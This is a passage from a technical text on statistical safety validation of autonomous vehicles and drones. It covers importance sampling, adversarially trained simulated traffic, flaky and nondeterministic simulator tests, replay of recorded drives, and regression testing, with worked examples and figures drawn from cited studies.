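A system's failure probability *p* can be estimated by running *N* randomly sampled simulations and counting the failures, of which *Np* are expected. A relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are, so a failure probability of one in a million requires about 100 million runs. At a minute per run, 1,000 computers would need about 70 days, and the developer would have to start again for the next software version. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) calls this method prohibitively inefficient for such rare failures and instead samples unsafe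 events more often.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let *P*(*x*) be the real probability of scenario *x*, *q*(*x*) the probability with which the tester draws it, and *I*(*x*) equal 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. Then

*p* = Σ *I*(*x*)*P*(*x*) = Σ *I*(*x*) [*P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*).

The right-hand side is the average of *I*(*x*) × *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over scenarios drawn from *q*, so the tester multiplies each outcome by the weight *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). If a scenario is 1,000 times more likely under *q* than under *P*, a failure in it counts as a thousandth of a failure.

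In the ideal case, every failing scenario has the same weight. Suppose one run in ten fails and each failure has a weight of 1 in 100,000. Then *p* is again one in a million. The relative standard error after *n* runs is √(0.9/(0.1*n*)) = √(9/*n*), so 900 runs give the 10% precision that took 100 million runs before.

Real weights are uneven. Suppose that a drone flies past a mast on its right. The strongest sideways gust on each flight follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the drone hits the mast if the gust pushes it to the right by more than 4.75 standard deviations, which happens on about one flight in a million. The tester draws gusts from a bell curve of the same width centred on 4.75, so half the runs end in a collision. The weight of a gust of strength *z* is

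exp(−4.75*z* + 4.75²/2),

or about 1 in 79,000 at the threshold and less for stronger gusts. In general, 10% precision takes

*n* = 100 × [(1 + *c*²)/*r* − 1]

runs, where *r* is the share of runs that fail and *c* the standard deviation of the failing runs' weights divided by their mean. With constant weights, the drone would need 100 runs. With these weights it needs about 540, still a tiny fraction of 100 million.

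### When the sampler overlooks a failure

Now suppose there is also a wall on the drone's left, and an equally strong leftward gust blows the drone into it. The true collision rate is then two in a million. Runs centred on a strong rightward gust almost never include a strong leftward one, so the tester would report one in a million, with a standard error of 10%, and would see nothing in the data to suggest that half the risk is missing.

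Adding a few leftward gusts is not enough. Suppose one run in 10,000 comes from a bell curve centred on a strong leftward gust. About 97% of studies with 540 runs would still contain no wall collision and would report half the true risk. Most of the others would contain a single wall collision, with a weight averaging 0.02, which would raise the estimate to about 19 times the true risk. The estimate would still be unbiased, meaning that its average over all such studies would equal the true risk.

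An estimate is unbiased as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero wherever a failure can happen, but in practice the tester also has to know roughly where the failures are. The search methods of the previous section can help find them, but the estimate will probably leave out any failure that the search misses.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

In traffic, a scenario consists of thousands of small decisions by many drivers, and its weight is the product of one ratio for each decision. If the tester changed every decision, the weights would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to change only a few decisions. Their earlier paper, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*,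 used hand-written rules instead.

1. Every tenth of a second, each background driver picks an action, such as braking or changing lanes, with probabilities taken from recorded human driving.
2. The program checks whether any of these vehicles could soon cause a crash with the tested car. If not, everyone drives naturally and the weight stays the same.
3. If one could, the network sets the probability that the most dangerous vehicle makes its most dangerous move.
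4. The program updates the weight. If people make this move once in 10,000 such situations and the network raises that to one in ten, the program multiplies the weight by 0.001 when the vehicle makes the move and by about 1.11 when it doesn't.

The training penalises the network for crashes with large weights, because such weights make the estimate unstable. "Dense" means the network learns only from the critical moments, for the reason Liu and Feng gave in their paper on the curse of rarity. In the motorway simulations, the training discarded at least 99.7% of the time steps.

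In one version of the training, the network collected its own training data as it learned, and the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues explain that such a network never learns about crashes it doesn't produce, and that it can reduce its penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. They solved this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that made the dangerous move 1% of the time.

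The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a 4 km motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
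| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first test, 0.32% of the runs with trained traffic ended in a crash. At that rate, constant weights would have given the same precision in about 9,300 runs, so the uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long.

For the last two rows, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove around an empty track among virtual cars. It received their positions by radio and its own from high-precision satellite positioning, so the test covered planning and control but not perception. Feng and colleagues also used a simpler traffic model than in most of their simulations, because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group to drive. The speed-ups of more than 100,000 times therefore apply only to simplified traffic. None of the speed-ups includes the computation needed to train the network, which ran on 500 processor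 cores. The driver models did not cover weather.

The headline of Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the reduction as a factor of 1,000, but the text reports 99.99% fewer test miles, which is a factor of 10,000. The simulations with the fuller traffic model support the factor of 1,000.

### Where the natural frequencies come from

The weights can be no more accurate than *P*(*x*), which for traffic comes from a model of human drivers. If simulated drivers keep slightly larger gaps at a roundabout than real drivers do, the tested car will crash less often in simulation than it would on the road.

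Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, built such a model for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. A neural network uses the recent movements of all the vehicles to predict a probability distribution for each one's next action. Because the recordings contain so few dangerous moments, this network alone produces far too many crashes. A second network corrects actions that would lead to a conflict, but the model sometimes skips this correction, with a probability tuned to match police crash records.

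Yan and colleagues' simulation produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 in reality. The match is weak evidence that the model is right, because they had tuned it to the real-world records. The simulated near misses also had realistic distances and time gaps, which is better evidence because the paper doesn't list these among the tuning targets. The researchers acknowledge that people may drive differently around automated vehicles, which would make even a perfect model of ordinary traffic slightly wrong for testing them.

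In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a crash rate for Autoware.Universe, based on simulated trips around Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The track has six junctions with traffic lights and three roundabouts, and the simulation assumed daylight, dry weather and speeds of up to 30 mph. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records. Autoware crashed about 3,010 times per million miles, or once every 330 miles. It also stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault its developers fixed after the tests revealed it.

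A system that crashes this often doesn't need importance sampling. Plain simulation would have reached 10% precision in about 33,000 miles, compared with 33 million for a car as safe as a human driver. The result is good evidence that this software was far from ready, but it hardly tests whether the method works for a nearly ready system.

It also shows how much such figures depend on the set-up. If each test was one lap, the 25 million laps in the table above imply that an older version of Autoware crashed about once every two million miles. The software is very unlikely to have become 6,000 times worse, so most of the difference must come from the roads, the traffic models and the parts of the system under test.

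### A small set of weighted cases

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, developed at Virginia Tech, that uses a fixed set of 118 weighted test cases instead of millions of simulated miles. The researchers started with 55,920 ordinary 15-second segments and 90 crashes from a large study of American drivers. They described each by 48 numbers, such as the car's lowest speed and its distance from the nearest vehicle. One algorithm selected 118 cases that differ as much as possible from one another, and a second weighted them so that together they resemble the whole collection.

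A system's score is its weighted number of crashes divided by the weighted distance, relative to the human crash rate. Qian and colleagues demonstrated this with a hypothetical system that failed five of the 118 cases. Its estimated risk ranged from 0.0001 to 13.9 times that of human drivers depending on which five it failed, so a system with a 96% pass rate can be very safe or very dangerous.

The wide range is also a weakness of the method. Of the 118 cases, 77 are more extreme than 99% of the collection, so the other 41 have to represent nearly all ordinary driving. Failing one of those 41 can change the score considerably, and passing one counts as passing all the similar situations that nobody tested. When the researchers scored the human drivers, the result should have been 1 but was 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.14, so the exam could not distinguish a system twice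 as safe as a human from one twice as dangerous. A system that passes every case gets an estimated risk of zero, and the formula then gives no confidence interval because it uses the logarithm of the estimate.

The failures in the demonstration were hypothetical, and no published work has yet tested driving software on the exam. The cases also leave out single-vehicle crashes, partly on the grounds that an ADS avoids the human errors behind most of them, so the exam would not penalize a system for driving off an empty road.

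In Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026), Feng Guo, one of the researchers, notes that companies choose safe environments for their first deployments, which biases comparisons with human drivers. An exam drawn from ordinary driving would address this problem with road data by giving every system the same conditions.

### When to stop testing

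Residual risk is the failure rate that remains after testing and repairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers should stop testing when this risk is acceptably low, but that they can't determine when that is from current scenario-based testing. Testing a system on every type of scenario on a list doesn't show how likely it is to fail in the next scenario it encounters in real use.

The number of faults found is also a poor guide to how often a system fails. Repairing a thousand faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years, like those in the IBM study, reduces the failure rate only as much as repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

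Their model compares random tests with tests spread equally over the scenario types. Suppose a system has one fault, which affects one of 100 scenario types, and the developer runs 1,000 tests. Suppose also that a single failure reveals the fault and that the repair is perfect.

| Where the fault is | Chance that random tests miss it | Chance that equally spread tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| In a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 real situations; the system fails in 10% of them | 99% | 35% |
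| In a type that makes up 1 in 5 real situations; the system fails in 1% of them | 14% | 90% |

Spreading the tests works better when the faulty type makes up less than 1% of real driving, the share it would have if all types were equally common. A developer who doesn't know where the faults are can't tell in advance which method is better.

It is sensible to stop measuring once the estimate reaches a target precision, such as the 30% that Feng and colleagues used, but reaching the target doesn't guarantee that the sampler has found every kind of failure. The tester who overlooked the wall would have met that target after about 160 runs.

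Zhao and colleagues also show how to account for the simulator's error. In their worked example, 17 of 500 real scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%), compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The first simulator reaches only 83% confidence. An improved one, with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, just meets the requirement. A further 50,000 runs then put its near-miss rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

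That narrow range applies to the simulator. With a tolerance of 2 points either way, the real rate could be from about 0.8% to 4.8%, which is wider than the range that the 500 real scenarios give on their own (1.8% to 5.0%). The problem is much worse for crashes, because 500 real scenarios would almost certainly contain none. Zhao and colleagues therefore want to combine such comparisons with other evidence, such as the quality of the physical models, but leave the method to future work.

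*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that current methods can't provide strong enough guarantees for essential properties of driving software. It recommends designing the software to behave more predictably. Even if that is right, an estimated failure rate can show that a system is unacceptable, as it did for Autoware.

### Which inputs matter most

Once a good sampler has made a few thousand runs, the limited number of runs is usually the smallest source of error. Errors in the assumed frequencies of rare events matter much more. If real gusts vary 10% more than the tester's bell curve assumes, the threshold for hitting the mast is only 4.3 standard deviations from the centre, and the collision rate is nearly eight times as high. Testers can discover this only by taking more wind measurements, particularly of strong gusts, not by simulating more flights.

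For cars, the equivalent inputs are the probabilities of other people's dangerous actions. If drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, crashes that require one cut-in will be twice as frequent as estimated, and crashes that require two independent cut-ins will be four times as frequent. The choice of roads can matter even more. The Ann Arbor roundabout has about 65 times as many crashes per mile as Michigan as a whole, so a small change in the share of such roundabouts on a simulated route can noticeably change the estimate.

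Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs, but not the number of real observations needed to estimate how often rare events happen. Measuring the frequency of an action to within 10% takes about 100 recorded examples. For an action that people take once in a million opportunities, that means recording 100 million opportunities, as many as the runs that plain simulation needed. Modellers can avoid this by estimating the probability of a rare combination from the probabilities of the more common events that make it up. If two independent events each happen once in 1,000 opportunities, 100,000 recorded opportunities are enough to estimate both probabilities, and multiplying them gives one in a million. But if the car ahead brakes hard and a neighbouring car swerves into the lane, both drivers may be reacting to the same obstacle, and the combination could be far more common than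 the product of the two probabilities.

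## Repeatability and replay

Importance sampling treats each scenario as having a fixed outcome, pass or fail. In many simulators, however, a car can hit a cyclist in one run and stop in time in the next, with the same software, scenario and computer. Engineers call such tests flaky. They are hard to debug because the failure may not recur when an engineer reruns the scenario. *SensoDat* (2024), a paper presenting a dataset of simulated car tests, warns that a flaky test can also stop an automated build even though the driving software has no fault. If a build includes 200 tests and each fails by chance once in 100 runs, about 87% of builds will contain at least one such failure.

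### Four different properties

A simulation is deterministic if the same starting conditions and inputs always produce exactly the same trace, which is the log of every position and reading over time. A test is repeatable if it always gives the same verdict. A result is reproducible if another laboratory also gets it using its own computers and perhaps its own simulator. Replay means rerunning an event recorded in a simulation or on a real drive or flight.

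Determinism guarantees repeatability, because identical traces always get the same verdict, but a test can be repeatable without being deterministic. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short scenarios in CARLA for *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. None was deterministic, but in 124 of them, ten runs all had the same number of each kind of violation.

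A simulation can also be deterministic on one computer but produce a different test result on another, whose graphics processor does the calculations in a different order. An engineer can replay the log of a real drone flight as often as necessary but can't repeat the flight exactly, because the gusts will be different.

Reproducing a result in a different simulator is harder still. In the SimFusion study, fewer than one in ten failures from the simpler simulators recurred in the detailed ones. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) addresses this by checking whether simulators agree. This filters out failures peculiar to one simulator, but it can discard a real failure that the other simulator is too crude to show.

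### Where the variation comes from

Many driving simulators run on game engines, which developers designed to produce smooth graphics, not to repeat runs exactly. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) lists the main sources of variation between runs.

One source of variation between runs is the order of calculations. A simulator divides its work among threads that run at the same time on several processor cores or on the graphics processor, and their order can change from run to run. Because computers round their results, a different order can give a different answer. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The same calculations in the same order always give the same rounding error.

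An error of 10⁻¹⁶ metres would have to double about 47 times to reach a centimetre. In steady driving it may never grow that large, because feedback control keeps correcting small deviations. But a small error can also change a decision. If a simulated driver changes lanes whenever the gap exceeds 20 metres, an error that moves the gap from 19.9999 to 20.0001 metres causes a lane change.

Variable time steps have a larger direct effect. Games often lengthen the physics step when the computer is busy. If the car from the parked van example brakes from 40 km/h on a dry road, a simple physics engine that holds speed constant within each step would make it travel 28 centimetres too far before stopping with 50-millisecond steps, and 56 centimetres too far with 100-millisecond steps.

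Messages can also arrive late. The driving software and the simulator are usually separate programs, and if each runs at its own pace, a camera image may reach the software one step after it should. At 50 km/h, a car covers 0.7 metres in a 50-millisecond step.

Finally, the system under test may itself make random choices. For example, some route planners try out random paths, and some robot-control networks turn random noise into movements.

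### A thousand identical runs

Chance and colleagues measured the effect in CARLA by running each of six scenarios 1,000 times, with the time step fixed at 50 milliseconds and the simulator set to wait for the program that controlled it. They also loaded the computer with unrelated work, up to 95% of its capacity. The table shows the standard deviation of a road user's position at the worst moment of each scenario. The researchers considered a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable.

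| Scenario | All data | Load up to 75%, data before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits the pedestrian, with a second car nearby | 59 cm | under a billionth of a centimetre |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | under a billionth of a centimetre | the same |

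Collisions caused the most variation between runs. About five seconds after the car hit the pedestrian, even the second car, which was not involved, began to vary. Chance and colleagues therefore advise ending a run at the first collision. That makes the data cleaner, but it would also leave out what the car does afterwards, such as dragging a pedestrian, as happened in the Cruise crash.

The standard deviation can hide rare outliers. In early trials, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by roughly 10 centimetres or more. Three errors of exactly 10 centimetres would give a standard deviation of 0.55 centimetres, which is within the 1-centimetre limit. The largest difference between any two runs would be a safer measure. A tester who stopped at 100 runs would have had a 74% chance of missing all three.

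The cars in this experiment followed fixed routes, with no driving software in control, so the figures don't include any variation from perception or from messages between the software and the simulator.

### Seeds, fixed steps and lockstep

A random number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so fixing the seed makes simulated sensor noise and traffic repeat. This works best if each component has its own generator. If they share one, adding a pedestrian whose simulation uses a single extra random number changes every later gust and lane change.

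Lockstep removes the effect of late messages. The simulator sends the sensor readings for one step and advances only after the autopilot has processed them and returned its motor commands. A shared clock alone is not enough, because the simulator could still advance before the commands arrive.

| Remedy | Variation it removes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seeds | random noise, traffic and planning | each seed tests only one of the possible sequences |
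| Fixed time step | dependence on the computer's speed | may run slower than real time, which rules out some hardware tests |
| Lockstep | late or missing messages | the slowest program sets the pace, and missed deadlines disappear |
| One thread on one core | changes in the order of calculations | most of the computer's speed |
| Limit on the computer's load | some of the variation in timing | fewer simulations at once |

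Partial measures can fail to remove variation. When Chance and colleagues gave the simulator priority over other programs, the variation on a busy computer fell but didn't disappear. Tying the simulator to one core reduced the variation by only 2%. In an earlier trial, the game engine's settings for determinism made no significant difference.

### How common flaky tests are

For *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati generated random tests for five combinations of driving software, simulator and road, and ran each test ten times. They fixed the available seeds and used the simulators' synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for its client program. The table shows the share of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others. Each row covers 1,000 tests, except TransFuser's, which covers 100.

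| Software and simulator | Rule: stay in lane | Rule: keep clear of other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in autopilot | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Pylot (modular) in CARLA | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| TransFuser (end-to-end) in CARLA | 40% | 4% |
| BeamNG's built-in autopilot, small town with traffic | 66.9% | 74.4% |
| BeamNG's built-in autopilot, empty single-lane road | 0.9% | not tested |

Amini and colleagues conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but the two built-in autopilots are different programs, so the difference could come from the simulator, the autopilot or both. The last two rows of the table use the same simulator and autopilot, yet their results differ greatly, so flakiness also depends heavily on the scenario.

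In Osikowicz and colleagues' CARLA experiment, the other 96 scenarios (44%) were flaky. They define flakiness more broadly, counting a scenario as flaky even if the car has one collision in some runs and two in others. In one scenario, a car in the next lane sometimes pulled ahead of the tested car before cutting in, which caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind, which caused a milder one. MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, had only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000, but those tests used simpler roads and different driving software.

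In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, the traces first differed within the first three sets of sensor readings. Osikowicz and colleagues attribute this to the way the simulator sets up the scene and expect runs to be much more reproducible if developers fix that. They may be right, but the first difference in a trace hides any later source of variation, so runs might still differ after the set-up is fixed.

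Testers often throw flaky tests away. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), for instance, reports discarding the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky. Amini and colleagues watched ten runs of each of 40 flaky tests. Only one test showed something physically impossible, when the streets vanished and the car was no longer on the ground. In 11, vehicles became unstable, for example by spinning round. The other 28 showed ordinary variation, such as a car that hit another vehicle in some runs but not in others. Discarding all 40 would have meant losing many failures that deserved investigation.

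### How many runs a test needs

Running each test once misses many of these failures. With Pylot, ten runs per test revealed 66 tests in which the car came too close to another vehicle, while single runs revealed 19. A test that could fail in this way therefore did so in roughly 29% of runs. (Not all the paper's counts are consistent. For CARLA's autopilot, ten runs revealed 645 such tests and single runs none. Only 66 were flaky, so about 580 must have failed every time, and single runs should have revealed those too.)

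Suppose that a failure appears in 30% of runs. The chance of missing it in *n* independent runs is 0.7ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires

0.7ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.7 ≈ 8.4.

Nine runs give at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure that appears in 30% of runs. For the same chance, a failure that appears in 10% of runs needs 29 runs, and one that appears in 1% needs 299, close to the 300 given by the rule of three. If the variation comes from the computer's load, consecutive runs may resemble each other, so it is safer to spread them over different times and machines.

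Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. However, a test that fails on average once in 50 runs has an 82% chance of passing all ten, so the shares of flaky tests reported in both studies are probably too low.

Amini and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of simulations by predicting which tests are flaky. They trained a classifier on each test's settings and the result of its first run, and counted a test as flaky if its scores varied noticeably, even if the verdict didn't change. For Pylot, the classifier found 76% of the flaky tests, and 92% of the tests it flagged were flaky. A search that used such predictions to decide when to rerun a test needed 3,631 simulations instead of 10,000, but the worst cases it found were somewhat milder than those found by running every test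 ten times.

### Shrinking a failure that comes and goes

Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and checking whether the failure remains. Suppose a rover leaves its track at the 17th of 20 waypoints. The debugging program drops the last three and restarts the rover from the 9th. If the rover still fails, the program tries starting from the 13th, then the 15th. If the failure disappears from the 15th but returns from the 14th, the engineer has four waypoints to study instead of 17.

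Delta debugging relies on each check giving a clear result, which a flaky test doesn't. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) therefore run each shortened test 30 times. They accept it only if the failure looks like the original one and is not much less frequent. If the original test failed in 15 of 30 runs, the shortened one has to fail in at least 12. A faster version usually runs a shortened test just once before cutting further. It does the 30 runs later and undoes the cut if the failure has gone.

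They tested the method on lifts, a robot arm and a small rover in Gazebo, but not on cars or drones. A neural network steered the rover around three circuits modelled on Formula 1 tracks. The table shows averages over these circuits for the version of the method that also looks for moments when the rover is standing still, because these are good points to restart from.

| Runs per full check | Time to shorten a test | Share of the test removed | Runs of the shortened test that reproduced the failure |
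|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 hours | 57% | 75% |
| 20 | 3.8 hours | 60% | 86% |
| 30 | 5.3 hours | 74% | 96% |
| 40 | 11.5 hours | 54% | 93% |

Each average covers only 15 attempts, and results varied widely, so the drop in the average between 30 and 40 runs per check may be due to chance. On one circuit, the failure appeared in 56% of runs of the shortened test when each check used 10 runs, and in 100% when each check used 30.

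Shortened tests usually reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues explain that removing the early part of a run also removes random events that could prevent the failure. The acceptance rule probably also helps, since it rejects tests that fail much less often and keeps those that fail more often.

If the method were applied to drones, a drone restarted in mid-flight would get a fresh position estimate unless the tester also restored the estimator's internal state. With a fresh estimate, a failure that depends on several minutes of accumulated drift would disappear, and the program would wrongly classify those minutes as essential to the manoeuvre itself.

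### Replaying a recorded drive or flight

If a simulation is deterministic, an engineer can replay a simulated failure exactly by saving the scenario, the seeds and the software version. The ACAS X searches returned to earlier moments of an encounter in this way. The engineer also has to control the order in which threads run if it affects the result. Chance and colleagues describe rr, a debugger that runs all of a program's threads on one core so that it can replay them in the same order.

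The log of a real drive or flight contains only what the sensors recorded. Feeding it to the software as an open-loop test is perfectly repeatable if the software is deterministic. This is a fair way to test a new version of a drone's estimator, but not its controller, which needs a closed-loop test.

In a closed-loop replay, where the other road users keep to their recorded paths, even a mild change in driving can soon cause a false alarm. Suppose that the original car drove at a steady 50 km/h with another car 20 metres behind it. The new software brakes gently, at 2 m/s². After *t* seconds it is

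½ × 2 × *t*² = *t*² metres

behind the original car's position. The recorded car behind doesn't slow down, so it closes the 20-metre gap and hits the tested car after about 4.5 seconds. Any real driver would have had ample time to brake.

One fix is to stop judging the run once the tested car is too far from the recorded path. With a limit of 1 metre, this replay would be valid for one second. The other drivers' behaviour stays real, but the test may end before anything interesting happens. Reactive traffic models allow much longer tests, but the result depends on how well the models imitate people. A compromise is to replay the recording until the hazard begins and then switch to the models. The hazard then starts from real positions and speeds, but the tester has to choose when to switch, and switching late can leave a simulated driver too little time to react.

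Recorded wind stays useful for longer than recorded traffic, because wind doesn't respond to what the drone does. But gusts vary from place to place, so a drone that takes a different route round a building should meet different gusts from those in the log.

### Does removing variation hide failures?

Fixing the random seed can make a test repeatable but hide a failure. If a failure appears in 30% of runs and the tester fixes one seed, there is a 70% chance that this seed always gives a pass. Rerunning the test with that seed won't reveal the failure, which will still happen in the real vehicle, where sensor noise and delays differ every time.

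A simulator's accidental variation is a poor substitute for real variation. In Chance and colleagues' experiment, the variation depended on how busy the computer was, which has nothing to do with road conditions, so the share of runs that fail because of it does not estimate how often the vehicle will fail. Accidental variation can still reveal faults, as it did with Pylot, and a tester should investigate those faults before removing the variation.

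Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish such accidents from intentional randomness, such as a simulated lidar that occasionally loses weak returns. Testers can base intentional randomness on measurements of the real system and use seeds to make it repeatable. They can treat delays the same way, keeping the autopilot and simulator in lockstep but delivering each command a few milliseconds late, with the delay drawn from measurements on the real flight controller.

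The tester then runs the scenario with many different seeds and saves each seed. If the failure depends on this randomness and occurs with 30% of seeds, it should appear with about three of the first nine, and an engineer can reproduce it every time with any seed that triggered it.

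## Regression testing after a software change

A regression is a fault that a software change introduces into something that used to work. For example, a change that stops a car from braking for windblown plastic bags might also make it brake late for small dogs. Regression testing means rerunning earlier tests after a change to catch such faults, so a failure that engineers can reproduce is worth keeping as a test.

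After changing conventional code, engineers can often rerun only some of the tests, because they can trace which parts of the program depend on the change. A new rule for choosing a parking space can't affect motorway lane changes if the two share no code or data. This reasoning fails for a neural network, because retraining adjusts a very large number of weights together and each output depends on many of them. Extra training on cyclists at night might alter how the network classifies a parked van at noon. A planner whose code hasn't changed may also behave differently, because the retrained network gives it different inputs. Skipping a function's tests just because nobody edited it is therefore unsafe.

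A model's behaviour can change even without retraining. A senior engineer told Song and colleagues that a model may behave differently after engineers convert and optimise it for the car's less powerful computer. Teams therefore test the converted model in simulation again.

### From a field failure to a release decision

Suppose a test car brakes too late for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. A typical response has five steps.

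1. Engineers retrieve the car's log and rebuild the event as a scenario.
2. They run the faulty software on it. If it passes, the scenario doesn't reproduce the failure, and a later pass would prove nothing.
3. They fix the software and check that it now passes, with enough runs to allow for flaky verdicts.
4. They rerun the rest of the suite to see whether the fix has broken anything else.
5. They decide whether to release the new version, and keep the scenario for future versions.

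Reproducing the failure, the first step, can be the hardest. Some of the people Song and colleagues interviewed described critical failures that appear only occasionally and logs that are hard to retrieve from cars in other regions. None knew of an effective general solution for failures that nobody can reproduce.

A single stored scenario is also a narrow test, since a fix that works when the pedestrian appears 18 metres ahead may not work at 16. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) turns one failure into a family of scenarios with the same root cause. The program extracts the pattern behind the failure from the scenario, the recorded run and the evidence of the violation. A language model then proposes different weather, routes or road users, and fixed rules turn the proposals into runnable scenarios. In the van example, rain could replace sunshine, but the pedestrian would still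 have to cross the car's path, because otherwise the software would pass whether or not the fix worked.

### How PX4 tests a change

According to PX4's *Integration Testing*, the project runs its integration tests, mostly in simulation, on every pull request (a proposed code change). PX4 starts a fresh copy of the autopilot for each test case, so one test can't affect the next. The tests include missions, failsafes and injected faults.

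When a developer proposed a change to PX4, such as *Add fuel tank status support*, an automated job ran the state estimator's tests and then checked whether the estimator's behaviour had changed. This is stricter than only requiring the tests to pass, and suits changes that shouldn't affect the estimator at all. A talk at Open Source Summit North America (2026) described a patch that lets an external program control reruns of the estimator on recorded flights, which makes deterministic integration tests possible.

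Simulation is only one part of the decision to release. PX4's *Release Process* aims for a new version about every six months, with three stages of testing:

- **Alpha:** a test team flies real drones through a standard set of manoeuvres on the main supported hardware.
- **Beta:** volunteers fly the new version on their own aircraft, including on longer missions.
- **Release candidate:** the code is frozen unless the maintainers vote to allow a critical fix. They then vote on whether to release it.

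Before a PX4 release can leave the alpha or beta stage, the developers must fix each known regression or judge that it needn't block the release. PX4 can therefore ship with known regressions.

Unknown faults also get through regression testing. The release notes for PX4 version 1.18 describe a fault in some of its return modes that dated from version 1.15 and persisted through three releases. A multicopter began to descend straight after its initial climb, while still flying towards the landing site, and could touch down short of it. PX4's square-mission test might have missed the fault even with the affected settings, because it checks that the drone disarms in time but doesn't check where it lands.

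Version 1.18 also added an automated test suite for real flight controllers. It installs the firmware over USB, checks start-up, communication and storage, and can fly a complete simulated mission on the board.

### What is known about car companies

PX4's tests, rules and faults are public, so outsiders can check them. For cars, the interviews by Song and colleagues are among the more detailed accounts. One interviewee described setting requirements before a test campaign and judging the results against them. Another described releasing software in stages, each with a mileage target. Engineering experience, deadlines and budgets also influenced when testing stopped.

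Song and colleagues combined these accounts into a six-stage process that turns failures on the road into new scenarios for the regression suite. No single company described the whole process, and nobody has yet evaluated it in an industrial project. The researchers relied on what the nine interviewees told them and did not observe the testing or inspect its records.

Evidence about named companies comes mostly from their own statements. Waymo describes its release reviews and Baidu describes its road tests, but neither account shows how many regressions the company caught or how many reached the public.

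### Comparing two versions on the same scenarios

The fairest way to compare two versions is to run both on the same scenarios, with the same random seeds where possible. Suppose a suite of 1,000 scenarios gives these results.

| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 940 | 12 | 952 |
| **Old version fails** | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| **Total** | 943 | 57 | 1,000 |

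Only the 15 scenarios whose verdicts changed help to distinguish the versions. If neither version were better overall, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of 12 or more new failures among 15 changes would be

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1)/2¹⁵ = 576/32,768 ≈ 0.018.

The numbers in the brackets count the ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 new failures. Doubling the result, to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction, gives *p* ≈ 0.035. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. A tester who ignored the pairing and compared 48 failures with 57 as if they came from separate sets of scenarios would get *p* ≈ 0.37, and could easily mistake the regression for chance.

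The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent. If all 12 new failures occur in slight variations of one junction, they provide little more evidence than a single observation. The comparison also favours the new version if many scenarios are in the suite because the old version failed them, as in the tests of the four-legged inspection robot.

A drop in total failures can hide a serious new one. Suppose a new version passes 12 scenarios that the old one failed, all minor lane departures on an empty road, but hits a child in a scenario that the old one passed. The number of failures falls by 11, and the same test gives *p* ≈ 0.003 in favour of the new version. Engineers should therefore examine every new failure, and a release rule can block any version with a severe one, whatever the total.

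A software change can also make behaviour worse without changing the pass or fail verdict. If the rule requires one metre of clearance, a car that used to leave three metres and now leaves 1.1 still passes. Comparing scores as well as verdicts would reveal the decline.

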